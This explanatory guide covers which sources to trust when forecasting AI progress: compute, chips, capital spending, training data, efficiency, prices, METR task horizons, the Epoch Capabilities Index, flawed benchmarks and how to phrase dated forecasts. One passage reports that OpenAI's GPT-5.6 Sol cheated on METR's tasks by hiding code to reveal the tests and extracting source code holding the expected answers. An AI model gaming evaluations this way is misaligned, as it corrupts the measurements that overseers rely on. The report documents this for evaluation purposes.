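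Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts with a hundredth of pre-training's compute would match it in eight months, after which total training compute would have to grow to sustain the pace. Epoch's reasons for doubt included shortages of good data and the difficulty of defining training compute when a large model writes training material for a smaller one. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on real work tasks, but settling the forecast requires a usable estimate of the GPT-6 models' training compute.

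### Chips and data centres

Computing capacity is easier to track than training runs, because chipmakers report revenue and large data centers are hard to hide. Analysts usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip with Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the unit on a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips, which matter a lot when a finished model serves users. By Epoch's newer index, which includes both, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for plain computing capacity.

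Stanford HAI reports that total accumulated AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports that the new capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The two rates measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Stanford HAI says that analysts infer the totals from revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and that the series for Nvidia and Google start in 2022, while those for other chip designers start in 2024.

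The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued from November 2026, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million. Either another site must overtake Hyperion or the doubling must slow. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so construction plans are a better guide to the next two years than the fitted curve, although companies sometimes miss their dates.

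It is harder to find out who uses the chips. Epoch AI says that OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, in gigawatts of electrical power: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Computing capacity grew faster than power, roughly quadrupling each year while power tripled, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch has less information about most other developers. In an article on the five developers with the most resources, its analyst admits to having no great estimate for each one, only enough information to estimate their combined share of the world total.

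### Capital spending

Capital spending, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The best source for past spending is the companies' own financial reports. Listed American companies publish these every quarter, and auditors check the annual figures. The totals are harder to compare between companies, because some headline figures include leased equipment and others don't, and Microsoft's financial year ends in June. They also cover the whole company, so Amazon's total includes warehouses, and the share spent on AI has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes a recent $68 billion increase in Microsoft's physical assets mainly to AI-related purchases.

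Press totals add up several companies' stated spending plans, so they are forecasts by interested parties. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays a count that the Financial Times made after first-quarter results. The four companies had spent $410 billion in 2025. By July Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), so totals from the spring were already out of date. In May Epoch AI wrote that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, which doesn't contradict the $725 billion total because it isn't limited to those four companies.

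Banks publish forecasts for later years, which company filings don't contain. Their analysts combine company plans with assumptions about chip supply, construction and future revenue. Some banks earn fees by arranging finance for data centres. A rater can use these forecasts to find out what investors expect, and can cite them as opinion. Past figures should come from the filings, with the companies and the reporting period named.

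The evidence on individual AI developers is thinner. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of this is rent for other companies' data centres, so adding it to Amazon's or Google's capex would count some of the same chips twice. Converting a developer's spending into training compute takes further assumptions. For example, when Epoch AI compared companies' final training runs with their total research spending, it matched each period's spending to the models released a quarter later.

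### Training data

The best-known forecast about data is *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), written with Epoch AI. It extrapolated the growth of training datasets and compared it with the amount of text available. It predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The revised version, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), predicted that models would use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with a central date of 2028. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* acknowledges that the first version's central date for high-quality text was 2024.

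The revised estimate starts with Google's index, which held about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in each input and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted for quality, because only 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on. They also adjusted for repetition, because training on the same text several times has the same effect as having three to five times more of it. The result is an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens.

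The largest training datasets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, they would take about 3.9 years to grow thirtyfold and match the stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which they would reach in 2028.

Both adjustments drew on research published after the first version. One group showed that carefully filtered web text could beat hand-selected collections, which undermined the old division between high-quality and low-quality text. Another measured how much a model gains from repeated passes over the same data.

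Demand grows so fast that even large errors in the estimated stock of data hardly move the date. The 95% interval for the indexed web spans a factor of 16, or only about three years of growth. The forecast depends much more on whether demand keeps growing at its past rate. Some developers also "overtrain", using more data than is efficient for training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Depending on how much they do this, the date falls anywhere between 2025 and 2030.

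The predicted period has begun, but at the end of 2026 nobody outside the companies can say whether the forecast is coming true. Stanford HAI reports that some leading researchers say the pool of high-quality text has already run out, but the companies that could confirm this do not publish the size of their datasets. Developers have also become less dependent on new public text. They prune and select the data they have, buy access to private archives, as Amazon did with the New York Times in 2025, and use synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data helps in post-training, but sees no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pre-training. The stock of human text will also become harder to measure because AI generates so much new online content, about 52% by early 2025 according to one study that Stanford HAI cites.

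A careful rating would therefore rate "developers use up public human text" separately from "a shortage of text slows AI progress". The first will probably happen soon, but it is hard to check. The second could be tested against other measurements, and the exhaustion forecast is only weak evidence for it.

### Efficiency and price

Developers also learn to reach the same performance with less compute each year, and credible estimates of this gain differ by a factor of up to 20. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a gain of about 3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and found a gain of about 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually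 be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) found 16 to 60 times, depending on which index of benchmark scores was used.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each estimate counts as "the same performance". The lowest rate is for text prediction, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Benchmark scores also reflect gains from post-training, including the tenfold saving that Epoch's staff described for GPT-5. A small model may learn from a larger model's output without the larger model's compute being counted. Models described as "comparable" can still differ substantially. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters, as comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which has an estimated 3 trillion. But its chart for a mathematics competition shows Olmo 3 at 78% and Grok 4 at about 93%, so the small model made roughly three times as many mistakes.

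Some forecasters multiply efficiency gains by the growth in compute to get "effective compute", so the choice of efficiency rate matters a great deal. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 225-fold in two years with threefold annual efficiency gains, and 90,000-fold with sixtyfold gains. The high rates describe how quickly cheaper models catch up with last year's best, and there is no good reason to assume that the best models improve as fast. For a forecast about the frontier, 3 to 6 times a year is the safer range. The higher estimates are more relevant to claims about when many people will be able to afford a capability that only a few laboratories have today.

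Developers publish their current prices per million tokens, so anyone can check them. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But the price per token doesn't show what finished work costs, because newer models often produce far more tokens for each answer.

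Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs 2 cents. Its successor costs $2 per million tokens but uses 50,000 tokens to reason through each answer, so each answer costs 10 cents. The price per token has fallen by 80%, while the price per answer has risen fivefold. If the old model is right one time in ten, the new one is right nine times in ten, and checking answers is free, a correct answer costs 20 cents from the old model and about 11 cents from the new one. All three comparisons are accurate, but a forecaster could draw a different conclusion from each.

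Few good public series track the price per completed task, because doing so requires choosing a fixed task, counting failed attempts and recording the tokens used. Energy measurements cited by Stanford HAI suggest how far that price can differ from the list price per token. For prompts of the same nominal length, GPT-5 used about 22 watt-hours at its high setting and 8 at its low one. List prices also reflect business decisions, such as discounts to win customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which could slow or reverse the fall in prices.

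The table lists the source to start with for each quantity. Some quantities have no single good source.

| Quantity | Best source | Known weakness | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | The developer's own figure, otherwise Epoch AI's database | Errors of 3 to 31 times; few estimates for recent closed models | Weekly search for new models |
| Growth in training compute | Epoch AI | Describes the largest models, not necessarily the best | Irregular; latest in November 2026 |
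| Chips and data centres | Epoch AI | Analysts infer totals from revenue and filings; the common unit ignores memory | Several times a year |
| Capital spending | Company filings | Cover more than AI; accounting differs between companies | Quarterly |
| Stock of public text | Villalobos and colleagues | Developers don't disclose dataset sizes, so nobody can check the forecast | One major revision, in 2024 |
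| What companies disclose | Wan and colleagues | Indicators changed in 2025, which weakens comparison with earlier years | Roughly yearly since 2023 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | No single source; cite a range and the definition | Estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year | Irregular |
| Price | Developers' price lists, with tokens used per completed task | A price per token ignores longer answers and failed attempts | Whenever a developer changes its prices |

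## Which sources can be trusted on what AI systems can do?

AI models have to be tested to find out what they can do, but the tests become outdated quickly. A benchmark that was too hard for every model one year may be too easy the next, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared directly with the old ones. METR and Epoch AI have each built a measure that puts old and new models on one scale, and many forecasts of AI capability start from one of these measures.

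### METR's task horizon

To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish it as quickly as they can. According to its measurements page, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. A typical long task might be debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault.

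METR then runs the AI model on the same tasks. It connects the model to a *harness*, software that gives the model its task and tools and returns the results of its actions. The model usually attempts each task six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them.

The next step is to fit a curve for each model. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions can be rewritten as

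odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% task horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, or one success per failure. Odds of 4 mean an 80% success rate, which gives

80% task horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose h, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is two hours. If β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and the model will succeed on about one in five eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Tasks from a large family of similar ones get less weight, so that sixteen variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the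 fit gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so anyone who quotes a horizon without its success rate can mislead readers by a factor of ten.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date for the models that led the field when they came out, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | Confidence interval |
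|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

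The first five rows come from METR (2026), the January announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the trend line. METR's January figures were 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the task horizon would grow 13-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 300-fold at the fastest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported a doubling time of seven months and a possible speed-up since 2024. Forecasters also disagree about whether the line should be straight or bend into an S-curve.

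### How precise the horizons are

Small choices of method affect the results more once a model can do most of the tasks. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models' horizons were too long. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert reports that Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The January figures predate the correction, so the 320-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 is probably too long and the 89-day doubling time is probably too short.

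Failing easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated 50% horizon, because it flattens the fitted curve and pushes its 50% point outwards. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR's analyst altered the data so that the model passed all of them, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Using other defensible curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

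The choice of tasks matters more than any of this, and often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models had not changed. A forecaster who compares a result from the old suite with one from the new will therefore be measuring partly the change of suite.

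The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. Only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR's analyst calculated that about 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too long, because some rank that high only because the estimator guessed too high. METR (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February, only weeks after releasing it. This is why METR labels anything above 16 hours unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview can support a claim that the model's horizon has passed some lower level, but not a claim about how far past it.

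A larger suite would not solve the problem that METR met in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the 50% horizon in three ways:

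- Counting the cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR does not endorse any of these figures. Under its usual rule, Sol was no better than Opus 4.6 had been four months earlier, but if cheating counts as success, it was more than twenty times better. METR instead judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess a model's danger, but a forecaster cannot cite this judgement as evidence that the trend continued, because METR assumed the trend to reach it.

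METR has since changed its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new assessment on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January doubling times for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

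The update also includes open-ended work, where models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both news stories say METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months. Anyone who cites a horizon should take the figure, its interval and the suite version from METR itself.

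### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour task horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026), in a note by one of the original paper's main authors, says many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support.

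The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but at very different levels. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore poor evidence of how much legal or clerical work an AI system can do.

Some critics think the measure is nearly worthless. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human timings come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR largely accepts the first objection, and lists the ways in which its tasks are cleaner than real work. The second objection affects the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as a typical expert, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling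 time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the errors were proportionally larger for longer tasks. That may be happening for a different reason, because the lengths of most of the longest tasks are experts' estimates rather than timings. If those estimates are too long, they inflate the strongest models' horizons most.

Data from inside the AI companies are a better test of realism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was thus roughly two or three hours in October, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

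In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons at 80% success. He finds about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google, and calculates that estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but argues that too much of the gap remains unexplained. His choice of the 80% point also widens the gap. The 80% horizon depends on the slope of the success curve as well as the 50% horizon, and messy tasks that fail for many reasons tend to produce a shallow slope, which shortens the 80% horizon.

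In OpenAI's figures, the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. A forecaster can cite METR for the growth of AI ability on well-defined software tasks, but a claim about how much work AI agents do inside a company needs data from that company.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR needs its own tasks, its own testers and weeks of work for each model. Epoch AI instead combines scores that already exist. The difficulty is that no model has taken every test, so a plain average would favour models with scores on easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with this by borrowing item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It also estimates a slope, which describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as models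 improve. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the slope. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 73%. Far below or above the benchmark's difficulty the scores hardly move, so a very easy or very hard test reveals little about a model.

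Models and tests can be placed on one scale because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and a newer one has taken B and C. Their scores on B show how much stronger the newer model is, and its score on C then shows how hard C is. Epoch AI does this with 41 benchmarks and, according to an account of its method, around 200 models. A model earns a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks.

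The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale is fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. These are reference points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, so it makes no sense to say that a model at 165 is 10% better than GPT-5. Equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in capability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ, where the statistical model determines the spacing of the points, and nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark, which will be more useful to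 most readers.

Naam relays a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% task horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then equal four doublings, a sixteenfold increase. The rule helps check whether the two measures agree. Some people also use this kind of conversion to estimate horizons beyond the range of METR's tasks. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an index of this type to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The press later reported a similar figure from METR's November update, but Todd's estimate was an extrapolation when he made it, and anyone citing it should have said so.

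Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number for capability, such as its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is "over-simplified". A model that excels at mathematics but struggles to operate a computer can have the same ECI as one with the opposite profile. Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI adds benchmarks and re-estimates the whole index, so a citation should give the date the value was accessed.

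Readers can also confuse Epoch AI's public ECI with Anthropic's similarly named internal index. Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few models have scores on both sets of benchmarks, so the link between the two scales is weak and a score on Anthropic's version cannot be compared with a public ECI score.

### When a benchmark expires or changes

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of coding ability. It gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and checks its repairs with hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. The tests for at least 59.4% of these rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the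 problems during training. By these figures, about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that wrote only correct repairs could lose around 16 points, while one that remembered the published answers might not. Small differences between the top scores were therefore weak evidence of differences in coding ability. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

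FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that Epoch AI published a second version under the same name in June 2026, after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems. The correction reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. The best score on that tier was about 5% in July 2025, before the correction. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

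The two scores come from different sets of problems, so a chart that plots them as one series needs a note. But the correction cannot explain the rise. Even if the errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible, a perfect model would have scored 58%, well above the actual 5%. A saturated tier also stops being useful for forecasting, because a better model than Astra could not score meaningfully higher on it.

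GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that let the model use OpenAI's own features for managing its context, the information it keeps available while it works. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores, since it tests every company's model the same way. The 99.9% score shows what the model can do with a harness that suits it, which might matter more to a buyer.

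A forecast that "an AI system will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would therefore be true with one harness and unproven with the other, so the forecaster needed to name the harness in advance. The choice of harness doesn't always make such a large difference. When METR moved to a new harness, GPT-4o's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, but only two of the five models METR compared did significantly better with one harness than the other.

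### Who publishes the figures

The table shows what a forecaster can reasonably cite each kind of source for.

| Kind of source | Good evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Levels and trends across several developers' models, measured in one way | Which model is best today |
| Government institutes | Dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release | Ability in fields they don't test |
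| Developers' system cards | Scores at release under stated settings; the developer's own safety decisions | Comparisons with rivals |
| Developers' data on their own research | What happens inside that company, and how it changes | Comparisons between companies; the cause of a speed-up |
| Yearly syntheses | Definitions, history and points on which many experts agree | Current levels |

Outside evaluators can be only partly independent of the companies whose models they test. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, but that the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review. It also warns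 readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

Independent evaluators also choose what to test. METR's list, as updated in May 2026, had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR tells readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. Evaluators are also slower than developers. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* in late November that OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, within days of METR's update. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's analysis, so it doesn't count as a second source.

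Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation, but they can get unusual access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Tests without safeguards show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but they may overstate what a member of the public can do with the released version. The institute also publishes a series on the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete.

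A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a new model, covering test scores, risks and safeguards. Developers choose the benchmarks and settings, and usually have access to unreleased models that outsiders don't. The figures can change quickly even within one company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces Anthropic's estimate of how much faster its models were improving than before. It was at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, and about 1.9 in METR's assessment about six weeks after the Opus card. Part of the rise came from adding newer internal models. On the public models alone, he writes, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

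METR's figure comes from 11 weeks its staff spent examining Anthropic's internal data, an unusual arrangement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about this estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

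Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Readers cannot settle this disagreement because of the redactions. A forecaster can cite METR for an acceleration on easily measured tasks, since even the bottom of its range is above 1, but should give low confidence to the 80% figure.

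OpenAI has published more detail about its own research. In October its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models, a difference that a single average would hide. OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much the agents help. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI measures how often agents complete tasks, while METR's Anthropic figure measures how fast benchmark scores rise.

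Yearly syntheses are good starting points for a newcomer, who should then follow their citations to the original measurements. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, puts its conclusions through expert review, and Stanford HAI's AI Index gathers many data series in one place. But Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the safety report, published an update in October 2025, nine months after the first edition, because a yearly report could not keep up (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, 2025). In that update, leading models answered about 25% of FrontierMath problems correctly. The hardest tier of that benchmark was saturated within a year.

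## How do you turn a trend into a dated probability?

Nobody can disprove the claim "AI agents are getting better", because it specifies no amount, task or deadline. METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is one way to measure progress. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. A planner might ask when a model will reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, and how much to trust the answer.

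### Writing the claim

The vague phrase becomes a forecast after five choices:

| Choice | In this case |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The 50% task horizon of a publicly released AI model |
| Threshold | At least 160 hours |
| Date | 29 February 2028 |
| Source | METR's own publications, not press reports of them |
| Resolution criterion | METR's main estimate decides, on whichever set of tasks it then uses. A lower bound counts only if it is itself at least 160 hours. If METR publishes no such figure, the claim is false. |

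The claim then reads: "By 29 February 2028, METR will have published a 50% task horizon of at least 160 hours for a publicly released AI model."

The required success rate affects the date far more than the exact length of a working month. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, extrapolate the same data but count a working month as 167 hours instead of 160. The extra seven hours are 0.06 of a doubling, which adds less than a week at the fastest recent rate. On their faster trend, models reach a working month in September 2027 at 50% success and in September 2028 at 80%.

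The resolution criterion needs the most work, because METR may be unable to measure 160 hours. According to The Decoder, METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared the general capability scores of 19 models with their task horizons and forecast 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. METR's estimate was "at least 16 hours". The forecast may have been accurate, but a forecast of 30 hours would have fitted that estimate equally well.

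The way METR counted the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated would also have determined whether a claim about 160 hours was true. The wording above settles this by relying on METR's main estimate. METR endorsed none of its figures for Sol, so the model would not have counted.

The forecaster also has to say which event the deadline applies to, such as a model's release or the publication of its result. Because METR sometimes publishes long after it starts testing, a model released in January 2028 might pass the threshold without METR publishing its figure in time. Finally, the forecaster should decide how to settle the claim if the series ends. In October 2026 Malo and colleagues described METR's series as no longer actively updated, and a month later METR published a new assessment with different tasks. A claim tied to Time Horizon 1.1 by name would have become impossible to settle.

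### Extrapolating the trend

A task horizon of 160 hours is 13.3 times as long as one of 12 hours, so the horizon has to double log₂(13.3) = 3.74 times. At 89 days per doubling, that takes 333 days. In the table, the wait starts in early February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Wait | 160 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's data since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
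| A round figure between METR's two recent fits | 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| METR's data since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| METR's data since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | February 2028 |
| The same data, rounded up as METR often does | 7 months | 26 months | April 2028 |

All five rows use the same starting model and the same threshold. The first and last rows are 15 months apart almost entirely because of how far back the forecaster's data go. Rounding 196 days up to seven months adds two months by itself. Each fit is also uncertain. For the data since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the crossing between March and September 2027.

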